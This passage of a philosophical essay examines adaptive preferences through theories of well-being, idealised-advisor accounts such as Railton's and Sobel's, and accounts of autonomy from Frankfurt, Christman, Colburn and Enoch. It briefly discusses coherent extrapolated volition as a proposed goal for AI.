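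Lemaire gave some of his reasons in an earlier paper, *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (2017). The paper argues that a subjectivist theory shouldn't be paternalist without saying so, which is a danger if the theorist replaces a woman's attitudes with better ones and then claims only to be respecting her wishes. It also allows that people's actual attitudes can be criticized from their own perspective. For example, if Jayamma values fairness in every other part of her life, someone could ask her why she doesn't value it at the kiln.

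That criticism does not apply if her attitudes all fit together. Suppose Jayamma takes pride in hard work, dislikes handling money and thinks fairness means each sex keeping to its place. A theory based on her actual attitudes then implies that equal pay would do little or nothing for her. She might still flourish more with different attitudes, but it is risky for a subjectivist to rely on this. If people can become better off by acquiring attitudes that are easier to fulfil, then teaching the poor to be content might also count as an improvement. Subjectivists need a measure that ranks a woman who wants more and gets it as better off than one who wants little and gets it, and counting satisfied wants will not always do that.

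### When a good life leaves a person cold

An objective-list theorist has no difficulty with someone who refuses a good, because equal pay, or the health and freedom that it buys, would be good for Jayamma whatever she thinks of it. The difficulty arises if she gets these things and they mean nothing to her. If she is healthy, has learned to read and has a say in how her village runs, but takes no interest in any of it and would not miss it, her life still contains a great deal that is good for her, according to an objective list. Railton's concern about alienation applies in full here, because it is hard to see in what sense these goods are hers.

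Most lists include enjoyment or personal relationships, so their defenders can say that a life without any feeling lacks something important. This answers only part of the objection, because the lists still count knowledge and political participation as good for the woman who is indifferent to them. Nussbaum's emphasis on opportunity helps more in deciding what a government should do than in deciding what benefits Jayamma. A library she is free to ignore doesn't violate her wishes, but the dispute is about whether it improves her life if she never goes in.

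Baber also raises a practical problem with lists of goods, which seldom include a way to choose between them. Vasanti had to weigh freedom from violence against food and shelter. All of these are plausible entries on any list, but she knew from her own ranking which mattered more to her. Baber raises the same problem for whole societies. Everyone agrees that it is good to live to a normal age, but a rich country can't use a list with that entry to decide whether to pay for its citizens to reach 85 or to help people elsewhere reach 60. Baber admits that a preference-satisfaction theory doesn't settle how to divide resources between people either. Its advantage is in comparing options for a single person.

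Hybrid theories combine the two requirements. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggested that what is good for someone might be to engage in worthwhile activities and to want to do so. Neither pleasure in something worthless nor an achievement the person didn't care about would then add anything to a life. A hybrid theorist can say that Jayamma's contentment with bad pay does her no good, since bad pay isn't worth endorsing. But he can't say that equal pay would benefit her while she rejects it, so the strict version gives the same answer as a preference-satisfaction theory in the case that Nussbaum cares about most. A looser version would give equal pay some value on its own and more if Jayamma came to welcome it. That version fits both intuitions better, but it would again attribute to her some good that she doesn't care about.

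### What the theories imply about the underfed woman

The underfed woman may go without only to keep her neighbours' respect. On Baber's account, she already prefers eating properly with her reputation intact, and would be better off if she could. Lemaire, Nussbaum and a hybrid theorist can all agree with this, and also that a visitor who gives her more food without changing the norms may not be helping her.

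Even if she would choose to go hungry in a society that divided food equally, preference-satisfaction theorists still have several reasons to say that eating is good for her. Hunger makes her weak and more likely to fall ill, and she may want very much to be strong and to see her grandchildren. Her wish that her sons eat well is also largely about them, so theories that count only preferences about one's own life would leave it out when assessing how her life is going. On these theories, she could get what she wants for her sons and be worse off herself, which is how most people describe a parent's sacrifice.

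The theories give different answers if she has thought about all this and wants the smaller share for its own sake, as the right way for a woman to live. A simple preference-satisfaction theory then implies that she is better off hungry, and Bruckner's test would not count against her preference if she endorsed it on reflection. On Dorsey's argument, she is in the same position as a nun who chose to fast when many other lives were open to her. An objective-list theorist would say that hunger is bad for her, but if he also lists devotion to one's family, he must work out whether it makes up for some of the harm. On a strict hybrid theory, her hunger has no value for her, and neither does the extra food unless she still values the health it would give her.

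Some philosophers also distinguish what is good for her now from what would have been good for her as a girl. She did not yet think that women should eat less, and she could have grown up to want other things. Even on a theory that goes entirely by her own attitudes, she might have had a better life if she had grown up eating as much as her brothers, although as an adult she would gain little from someone making her eat more.

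## Would reflection reveal what a person really wants?

Preference-satisfaction theorists can hold that what is good for the underfed woman depends on her idealised preference, meaning what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly, rather than on what she wants now. The idea goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) counts John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among its many later supporters. The theory gives plausible answers in cases of simple mistakes. Someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water would not want to if she knew what it was, so the theory doesn't imply that drinking it would be good for her.

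### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at moments when they might affect what she wants. Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive this process. A man who has disliked dogs since one bit him in childhood might lose the aversion if he kept reminding himself how rarely dogs bite. Nobody has to tell him that dogs are worth liking, because the process relies only on what Brandt called "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995).

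Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt required only established facts, whereas Railton required full information. The difference would have mattered for a smoker in 1920, when nobody had yet established that cigarettes cause lung cancer. His wish to smoke might have survived Brandt's therapy, but Railton's version would have taken the link to cancer into account.

Railton also changed whose wants count, and for whom. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he imagined a person, A, and an improved version of him, A+, who knows everything about A's body, mind, history and surroundings, and who makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. A's good is then "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want". Vasanti's decision about her violent husband shows how this works:

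1. Begin with Vasanti as she was. She hated the beatings, but she wanted food and shelter even more, and she thought nobody would take her in.
2. Imagine an adviser, Vasanti-plus, who is Vasanti with all the facts and no errors in her reasoning. She knows that the family will take Vasanti back, and she can picture life with them in detail.
3. Ask what Vasanti-plus would want for the actual Vasanti, who still lacks this knowledge. She would want her to ask her family for help and then to leave.
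4. Conclude that asking and leaving are good for Vasanti, even though she doesn't yet want to do either.

Vasanti needs to ask the family, but Vasanti-plus already knows the answer and has no reason to ask for her own sake. A theory that defined Vasanti's good as whatever she would want for herself if she knew everything would therefore wrongly leave out asking. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's theory as designed to avoid it.

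The case is an easy one. Vasanti-plus hates the beatings because Vasanti does, and she reaches a different conclusion only because she knows more.

### Comparing whole lives

Vasanti-plus had two options to compare, but an adviser who had to say which whole life would be best for someone would need to know what every possible life was like. Sobel argued in the 1990s that nobody could know this. In his example, an adviser who has gone through many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody would.

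Sobel considered a way round this, in which the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by the user crazy88, explains why Sobel thought this would fail. Remembering a life among hundreds of others may be so unlike living it that the adviser misjudges it, and the process might drive her mad.

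Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, argued that the idea of such an adviser might be incoherent. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper that some choices are about what sort of person to be, such as the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character on which to base a preference.

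Norlin is not convinced that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person herself is capable of knowing, which would demand much less. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, includes another reply, that the adviser need not be infallible. This helps anyone who treats her verdict as evidence, but not a theorist who thinks her verdict is what makes a life good, because she could not then be wrong. That theorist would do better to accept that some lives are incomparable. If the adviser can't rank the sympathetic life against the obtuse one, neither is better, and she can still tell Vasanti to leave her husband.

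### Why the adviser's wishes should matter

Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that her adviser's wishes might not. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, and that empathy may make the adviser want the actual woman to be kinder. But if the actual woman has no empathy, she may not care what such a different person wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order the chocolate dessert because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

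Brandt's therapy has a similar problem. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him. The therapy might well remove that aversion, but the man who would have to move still has it. Velleman also argues that how people represent the same facts can change what they want. A patient who watches a film of heart surgery may refuse the operation, while another who reads the survival rates may agree to it. It is not obvious which patient has faced the facts in the right way.

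Railton's theory easily handles the dessert case, because the adviser knows that her actual self hates chocolate and so wants that self to order something else. She also knows whether the professor would pine for Harvard for years or forget it in a month. Sobel adds that a good is not alien to a person just because she doesn't want it yet. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream if she tried it has an ordinary reason to try it, and it would be odd to avoid asking local people about restaurants just because their information might change what one wants.

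The blunt friend is a harder case, because she could learn everything she is able to understand and still not care. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting people's personal ideals among their motivations. If the blunt friend would like to be kinder, her adviser's wish connects with something she already cares about. Rosati's objection still seems right if she has no such ideal.

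The adviser might also look down on the person she advises. Sobel thought that someone used to a far richer existence might see an ordinary life the way most people would see their own after severe brain damage, and decide that her actual self would be better off dead. She would know that her actual self enjoys her life, but she might not give that enjoyment much weight.

### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asked why informed wants should have more authority than actual ones. People repair a watch so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. Likewise, it makes sense to correct a person's wants if they are supposed to track a separate truth about what is good for her. Preference-satisfaction theorists deny that there is such a truth, so they can't give this reason for correcting wants. Enoch therefore suspected that they appeal to informed wants only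 because people's actual wants give implausible answers.

Sobel answers that there is something to track, namely what the options are like. Ice cream makers who want to know which flavour someone likes best will clear her palate between tastings and make sure she is about equally hungry each time. They don't need a theory about which flavour she ought to like, because they just want her to react to the actual taste. On this view, a person who wants something she has misunderstood doesn't quite want the thing as it really is. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. We can say that his wish rests on a misunderstanding without deciding what is really valuable.

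Enoch rejected this in a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had allowed from the start that his objection might not apply to theorists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that Brandt and Railton are among them. If Sobel is right, though, his argument justifies idealising the adviser only by giving her an accurate picture of each option. It does not justify making her braver, more independent or less attached to tradition, and these may be the changes that matter most for adaptive preferences.

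### Reflecting with inherited standards

Suppose the underfed woman's adviser knows exactly what hunger does to the body, can vividly imagine meals in a family that shares equally, and never reasons badly. The adviser still has to weigh all this against being a good wife, and she starts from the actual woman's values. If these include the rule that a good wife eats last, the adviser may want the woman to keep doing so. On Railton's theory, going hungry would then be good for the woman. The philosopher Anita Superson made this objection in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), arguing that requirements such as full information don't rule out the desires that oppression produces.

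The best reply is that full information includes the history of one's own values. Carlsmith also describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would feel differently if she knew she had taken it up to impress people. The underfed woman might similarly learn that men made the rule for their own convenience, or that wives in the next valley eat as much as their husbands and nobody thinks less of them. Brandt thought that many wants people absorb from their parents and culture would fade if they faced such facts. The women of Andhra Pradesh changed their minds after the government programme, though it is hard to tell whether the programme gave them new facts or new standards.

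But learning where a value came from changes a person's mind only if she objects to the source. The underfed woman may know that her mother taught her to eat last, and be grateful for it. Her desire to be a certain sort of person may come from the same source as her desires about food. She has made no mistake of fact or logic that her adviser could correct.

Superson added the condition that the person must appreciate her own equal worth. This would probably give the answer most people want, but the theorist would then be relying on a standard that didn't come from the woman's desires, as Enoch suspected. Sobel's defence doesn't cover this case either, since the woman can know exactly what a full meal is like and still think she ought to go without. Even someone who doubts that relying on actual attitudes would work any better therefore has a good reason to agree with Lemaire that idealising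 is the wrong remedy for adaptive preferences.

### Choices that change the chooser

Sometimes it isn't clear which version of a person should do the reflecting. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed choices such as whether to have a first child. Paul argued that people can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and that having a child may change what they care about most. A perfectly informed adviser would know what it was like, but someone would still have to decide whether the adviser should judge by the person's values from before or after becoming a parent.

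A childless woman and a mother may each reflect carefully and still prefer the life she has. The childless woman may foresee that she would adore her child and still not want to become someone whose happiness depends on one. The mother may remember the freedom she used to have and not want it back. Former and current colostomy patients also disagree about life with the bag, though both groups have lived with it.

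The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed taking a weighted average of how a person's past, present and future selves rate each option. Suppose a woman rates staying childless at 7 out of 10 and having a child at 4. If she stays childless, she will still rate that life at 7, but if she has a child, she will come to rate motherhood at 9. If her past selves are ignored and the other two count equally, motherhood averages 6.5, which is less than 7, so she should stay childless. If her later self counts for twice as much as her present one, motherhood averages about 7.3 and she should have the child. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom in choosing the weights. The calculation works only if the mother's 9 and the childless woman's 7 are on the same scale.

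*Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, argues that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while she is leading it, not by how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. In this example that would favour having the child, 9 to 7. The view is less attractive when applied to upbringing, because it implies that raising a girl to be delighted with small portions could be better for her than raising her to want more and be only fairly satisfied. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a similar point about addiction. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't regard that as a reason to give him any now.

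### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed idealised preferences as a goal for AI, summed up as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", with several further conditions. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes a very advanced AI that would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. It would then act to the extent that most of them would agree. The same person's wishes could develop in different directions, so the proposal still faces the problem of finding a single viewpoint. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating several versions of each person and letting them vote and bargain, but someone would have to decide which versions to include, and none of them would have lived every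 life. People might also reject the wishes of such changed versions of themselves, and those wishes might still reflect the standards people grew up with. Enoch's objection has less force if the procedure is only a way of finding out what is good for people, but it applies again to the moral theory that Arbital pairs with the proposal, which holds that what is right depends on what an idealised version of oneself would want. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, and Arbital describes it as far too difficult a goal for the first very advanced AI.

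### What reflection can correct

Reflection is most useful when someone lacks facts, like the Walmart employee, or has reasoned badly, like the fox with the grapes. A critic can point out either mistake without claiming to know what is worth wanting.

Reflection is a less reliable check on influences that don't depend on a false belief. A filmgoer who learns about the single-frame adverts may be annoyed and still want the ice cream. Someone who has come to care less about schooling after years without it may know exactly what she is missing. The underfed woman may judge her hunger by the same norms that led her to accept it. Careful thought could change these wants, but it could also leave them as they are or make them more consistent with one another.

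If someone would give up a preference once she learned a fact, telling her the fact will often be enough, as it was for Vasanti. If she keeps the preference after learning all she can, it may be her own considered view of how to live, or her upbringing may have shaped both the preference and the way she thinks about it. Further reflection won't necessarily show which.

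## When is a preference a person's own?

The underfed woman learned from her mother that a good wife eats last, but a woman who thinks wives should eat as much as their husbands learned that from somebody too. *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), by the philosopher John Christman, starts from the fact that outside influences shape everyone's values. If being influenced were enough to make a preference less a person's own, nobody would have any preferences of her own. An account of autonomy therefore has to explain which influences have that effect. It doesn't have to show that the preference is good for her, since a preference can be a person's own and still be a mistake.

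"Autonomy" covers two things, which Enoch calls sovereignty and non-alienation. A person is sovereign over a matter if she has the final say on it. She is non-alienated to the extent that her own deep commitments determine how the matter goes. The two usually go together, but they can conflict. Suppose a smoker sincerely wants to quit but keeps giving in, so his wife throws away his cigarettes. His life now fits his commitments better, but his wife has overridden his sovereignty over whether he smokes.

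The underfed woman has sovereignty over what she eats, since nobody takes her food and a visitor who forced her to eat would violate that sovereignty. Enoch remarks that if this is small comfort, there may be something superficial about sovereignty. Her non-alienation is in doubt, because it is not clear that the commitment she lives by is really hers.

### Wanting to want something

In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin based their accounts of autonomy on people's desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. Frankfurt called the second desire higher-order. On his account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it at this higher level. Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept or try to change them in light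 of higher-order preferences and values.

The addict is the theory's strongest example. He takes the drug because he wants it, yet in a clear sense the desire moves him against his will, and the theory explains this without having to show that drugs are bad. The theory is also neutral about what people want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this neutrality appealed to many feminists because it allows that a woman who prefers to care for her family can be as autonomous as one who prefers to rely on herself.

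The philosopher Marilyn Friedman proposed a hard case for the theory in 1986. A woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be a wife who has no such disobedient wants. The theory implies that she would be more autonomous if she overcame her dislike of the dishes and washed them. Friedman thought the opposite was at least as plausible. Colburn explains that her wish to be obedient looks like the product of brainwashing, and that being a higher-level want does not make it any more hers. She may even have formed it by adapting to a society that had little to offer an independent-minded woman.

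Adding a third level, at which she is glad that she wants to be obedient, wouldn't help, since her upbringing could have produced that too. A hypnotist could in principle implant the desires at every level. Friedman suggested that autonomy might depend on how well a person's desires and principles fit together, with no level having special authority. Christman replied that brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, which that person might then live by for the rest of her life.

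People's higher-order attitudes can also rest on mistakes about themselves. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue and breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving. But he is still married and was raised as a Christian to be faithful, so when he reflects, he decides that he feels only a relative's friendly concern. Critics of theories based on reflection can say that Jude is more himself when he stops reflecting.

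The theory needs a reason why the higher-order desire should take priority in such cases. Colburn suspects that the theory's appeal comes from another idea of autonomy, which would have to provide that reason.

### Learning where a want came from

Christman kept the idea of reflection but made the person reflect on her history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman originally set. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

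1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention
2. her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman's best case is a woman devoted to revolutionary politics who recovers a suppressed memory and realises that she is devoted only because she was once kidnapped and tortured. Christman says that if she would disavow her politics on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. Frankfurt's theory has difficulty explaining why, because she may have endorsed her politics at every level before the discovery.

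The first condition needed revision. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman admitted that someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods his crotchety old teacher used. The student would have resisted those methods if he could, yet his love of the piano seems his own. The later version of the test asks how a person would feel about the trait itself, given how it developed. Someone may think his parents were too strict and still accept how he turned out.

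A person fails Christman's later test only if, on reflection, he would feel deeply alienated from the trait, meaning that he would want to reject it and resist its effects, and would experience it as something like an external force. This test depends on the person's own reactions, so it differs from Enoch's non-alienation, which a person can lack without feeling alienated in Christman's sense.

Christman set the bar there because most people have mixed feelings about themselves, and he didn't want an account of autonomy to require wholehearted approval. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, thinks he set it too low, since many cases fall between wholehearted endorsement and deep alienation. For example, a solicitor may discover that he chose law only to please his father, and regret it without wanting to leave. He passes the test, although it is at least debatable whether the career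 is his own. Christman himself pointed out another weakness in the test, that a person's imagined reaction might depend on chance circumstances. The revolutionary might disavow her cause if a friend told her the truth but cling to it if the police did.

The hardest cases are people who would accept how they came to want something because they have absorbed the values that led them to want it. The philosopher Paul Benson described an eighteen-year-old student who does very well at college and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. She seems to have absorbed the fashion industry's idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance. If someone told her where the idea came from, she might well agree and go on believing it. Benson argued that such norms are so deeply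 ingrained that she would not have resisted them even if she had been aware of acquiring them.

Christman's best reply is that reflection doesn't count if something distorts it so badly that it can have only one result. His examples include drugs, torture, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. That might cover the underfed woman, if nobody ever let her question the rule about who eats first. It is much harder to see how it covers a bright student at a good college. Christman also says that everyone's self-reflection is systematically distorted to some extent, so he needs a way to tell a damaging upbringing from an ordinary one. He can't call an upbringing damaging just because it leaves a woman content with an unfair share, since his account is supposed to be neutral about what people end up wanting.

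Christman argues for letting the person herself judge whether her preferences are her own. For any process that a critic says destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. Colburn gives an example in a footnote. Someone who has failed to change her own wants might ask an expert in secretly changing people's preferences to change hers. Because she chose this, her new preferences seem to express her self-government. The argument shows that it would be a mistake to condemn a process without considering what the person thinks of it. But the underfed woman never asked anyone to shape her preferences, so a theory can treat her differently from someone who did.

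### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions. The first is endorsement, which means that the person would judge the thing valuable if she reflected on it, even if she never has. For example, a talented geneticist and pianist may go into cancer research without ever comparing it with a concert career, and still be able to explain her choice if someone asked. The second is independence, which means that her reflection is, or would be, free from influences that undermine her deciding for herself.

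That is vague, as Colburn admits. Dworkin also thought that autonomy required independence, and he asked for a principled way to separate influences that subvert people's reflection, such as hypnosis and subliminal messages, from those that improve it. Colburn proposes that one thing which destroys independence is covert influence, meaning an influence that explains a preference only as long as the person is unaware of it. Crisp's cinema, with its single-frame adverts, shows how this works:

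1. A woman who arrived not wanting ice cream wants some by the interval, and says that this is because ice cream is delicious.
2. An observer who knows about the adverts would explain her preference by the adverts alone, because she thought ice cream was delicious when she arrived and didn't want any then.
3. Suppose she finds out. She may come up with reasons of her own for having ice cream, such as the heat, and these then explain her preference. Or she may reject the desire, and if it persists it becomes an unwanted craving.
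4. In both cases, the adverts alone no longer explain a preference that she sincerely takes to be hers. They could do so only while she didn't know about them, so the influence was covert.

A person's own explanation of what she wants is normally part of the explanation that anyone else would give. Colburn says that he is committed to playing the harp because he set himself to learn it years ago, and someone who knew him would say the same. But the filmgoer's explanation is irrelevant to why she wants ice cream. Similarly, if a cult has brainwashed a member, her account of seeing the light is irrelevant to why she wants what she does.

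Crisp thought that much ordinary advertising works in a similar way. His example is a cosmetics brand called Pongo Peach, which the adverts link to the customer's unconscious desire for adventure, though she thinks she buys it to look good. If the adverts openly told adventurous people to use it, the connection would be laughable and nobody would act on it.

The idea of covert influence also solves a problem that Elster left open. He thought character planning was better for autonomy than unconscious adaptation, although in both cases the person's wants change because her options are limited. But he offered no definition of autonomy that could explain the difference. He described autonomy only as whatever remains after setting aside desires that come from processes such as adaptation, so he could not use it to show what is wrong with adaptation. Colburn finds three attempts to draw the distinction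 in Elster's work and rejects them all.

- Elster called adaptation a "purely causal process", unlike conscious planning. But conscious planning has causes as well.
- He also said that adaptation takes place without the person's knowledge. But hunger and sleepiness usually arise without any conscious decision, and they don't make eating and sleeping a threat to autonomy.
- Finally, he said that drives shape adaptive preferences, while in character planning the work is done by meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. But Friedman's wife might unconsciously suppress her dislike of washing up because she wants to be obedient, and this would count as character planning. Meanwhile, someone who is always hungry might deliberately learn to like cheap food so that she can eat more. She seems to be planning her character, although a powerful first-order desire is behind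 it.

Colburn distinguishes the two cases by whether the person could keep the preference while knowing what explains it. The fox can't keep believing the grapes are sour if it knows that it believes this only because they are out of reach. The employee who missed his promotion can know that he taught himself to enjoy his free time because he couldn't get the top job, and still enjoy it. His new preference can be fully autonomous, provided that he would also endorse the sort of person he has tried to become.

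Colburn's test has more trouble with influences that work even when people know about them. In step 3 the filmgoer either finds new reasons or rejects the desire, but she might instead keep wanting ice cream because of the adverts. The influence is then no longer covert, so the test gives no reason to deny that the preference is hers. That seems about right for ice cream. She is like someone who buys a loaf knowing that the bakery blows the smell of bread into the street.

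Colburn's test seems to fit the underfed woman less well. She can truthfully say that she eats last because her mother taught her that good wives do, and an observer would give the same explanation. The norm works without being hidden from her, and it may work better because she knows it was her mother's. Christman raised this difficulty for a similar view, observing that conditioning can be so strong that a person still identifies with her desire after learning its source. Colburn can consistently say that the woman lacks independence, since he claims only that covert influence is one thing that destroys it, but he doesn't say what else does. His test picks out influences that would stop working if people knew about them, which usually isn't true of a successful upbringing.

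### When injustice shapes a preference

Enoch imagines a woman who prefers to go hungry, fully identifies with that preference, and has no rebellious desire at any level. She meets every condition for autonomy in Frankfurt's theory, but Enoch thinks she is less autonomous than she would be if she had doubts. His argument applies to every theory that bases autonomy entirely on something internal to the person, including Christman's. The more completely a society oppresses someone, the fewer doubts she is likely to have, so these theories imply that she is more autonomous the better the oppression works.

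A defender of Frankfurt could accept this result. If the woman does not object to her hunger in any way, perhaps there is no self whose wishes the hunger violates, however bad it is for her in other ways. Enoch finds this especially depressing because it would mean that oppression had succeeded completely, and he would accept this conclusion only if no better theory were available.

Enoch accepts that adaptive preferences are often irrational in one respect. Good reasons for wanting something normally concern the thing itself. A large payment for believing that the number of stars is even would make the belief profitable, but it wouldn't be evidence that the belief is true. Likewise, the composer may come to prefer philosophy because longing for a musical career makes her miserable. Her misery is a reason to stop wanting that career, but it doesn't show that philosophy is any better than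 music.

Enoch thinks this irrationality doesn't make her preference less her own. She can shape her own life while responding to the wrong kind of reason, just as vain or stubborn people can shape theirs. Her preference also passes nearly every other test of autonomy, since she may endorse it at every level and accept its history.

Enoch also rejects the idea that a preference's content can make it non-autonomous. Suppose a woman gives up food for her husband purely out of love, in a society where nobody expects this. Her preference has the same content as the underfed woman's, but it seems to be her own. Or suppose other people use unjust means to replace someone's bad preferences with good ones. The content of the new preferences is fine, but their origin is still a problem.

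Enoch concludes that a preference's causes matter, and that the important question is whether they wronged the person. A preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards her caused it in the appropriate way, even if she now endorses it. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because the vine was too high, which was no injustice to him. If he had been entitled to grapes within his reach, and Aesop had moved them because he needed a story, the fox's change of heart would not have been autonomous. Enoch says that people in this position are less like people who author their own lives than like pawns in someone else's game.

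The words "in the appropriate way" are needed because of cases like this one. If a kidnapper locked Enoch in a room for years with a piano and little else, he might come to love playing it. An injustice would have caused the preference, but he thinks it would still be his own, because the wrongness of the kidnapping would have nothing to do with why he took up the piano. He admits that he can't give a general rule for telling such cases apart. A rule might be hard to find even for cases of oppression. If a woman wants little because food was short, and a drought would have had the same effect on her, the injustice behind the shortage looks as incidental as the kidnapping. The underfed woman who has absorbed the idea that her hunger matters less than a man's is a clearer case, because that idea is itself unjust.

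Autonomy is a matter of degree on this account. A preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in producing it. Someone with a demanding theory of justice might have to conclude that hardly anyone's preferences are fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this possibility and thinks it would be a problem with politics, not with his theory.

### Hardship without injustice

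Enoch's test has difficulty with preferences whose distortion is nobody's fault. He considers someone who has learned from poverty to settle for very little. If the poverty was unjust, the preference isn't fully autonomous. If it wasn't unjust but the person's higher-order desires conflict with his low expectations, he lacks some autonomy for the reason Frankfurt gives. If there was neither injustice nor inner conflict, his preference may be fully autonomous.

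Suppose two farmers' daughters grew up equally hungry, one because a landlord illegally took her family's grain and the other because her family's crops failed for lack of rain. Both now prefer a life of small meals to anything better, and they think and feel exactly alike. According to Enoch's test, the first daughter's preference is not fully her own, but the second's may be. A defender of the test could say that another person interfered only in the first daughter's life. That gives her a complaint against someone, but it doesn't show that the second daughter had any more control over what she came to want.

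Enoch allows that false beliefs, and not only injustice, can undermine autonomy. In a footnote he says he is not sure what to think about the fox and the composer, and asks whether living by their preferences would amount to non-alienation. So he could add a condition that covered the second daughter, but he would need one that didn't also count against the composer, whose circumstances, through nobody's fault, kept her from what she most wanted.

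The ice cream example raises a different problem. Most people would say the adverts wrong the audience because they bypass people's judgment. But Enoch holds that the injustice that undermines a preference's autonomy can't be the attack on the person's autonomy itself, because that would make the explanation circular. He would have to find some other wrong, such as the cinema deceiving customers who had paid only to see a film. That seems a less direct explanation than Colburn's of why the desire isn't their own.

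### Self-respect and power

Some philosophers think an account of autonomy can deal with oppression only if it also considers what people want, how they regard themselves or what power they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts substantive if they build in such values, and constitutively relational if they treat a person's social circumstances as part of autonomy itself.

The strongest of these accounts restrict what a person can autonomously want. Natalie Stoljar has argued that a woman is not autonomous insofar as false norms of femininity motivate her, such as the idea that her worth depends on pleasing men. On this view, Benson's student lacks autonomy because a false norm governs what she wants, even if she is clear-headed, well informed and content with her upbringing.

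Weaker versions allow people to want anything but require certain attitudes or abilities. Some require self-respect or a sense of one's own worth. In his early work, Benson required "normative competence", the ability to recognise and appreciate the standards that apply to one's conduct and to use them in deciding what to do. Susan Wolf's version requires an ability to tell right from wrong. She imagines JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raises him to share his values. JoJo does what he really wants, but Wolf thinks he is not free because his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with his actions.

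Marina Oshana argues that autonomy depends on conditions outside a person's mind. Autonomous people must have actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of their lives, which a slave lacks however contented he is. Her account is about whole lives over time, so a slave could presumably have some preferences of his own, such as a love of singing, without being autonomous.

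Restrictions on content are hardest to defend in the case of women who have thought carefully about a restrictive custom and accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women say this severely limits their education and movements and makes them depend on men, but they also value the modesty the veil expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She would call a choice autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious mental impairment or outright coercion. But that standard is so low that the underfed woman and the student would both meet it.

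If a person is autonomous only when she wants the right things, it is hard to see what autonomy adds to wanting them. Accounts that require self-respect mostly avoid this objection, but they may count the underfed woman as autonomous. She might be proud of her self-control and think it makes her a better person than her greedy husband. A theorist could insist that real self-respect means seeing one's own hunger as no less important than anyone else's, but that comes close to restricting what she can want and still be autonomous. Oshana's account is the easiest of these to defend because she can say that the Pirzadi women lack power over their lives without suggesting that they have been fooled. However, it is little help in deciding whether any particular preference is their own.

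### The accounts side by side

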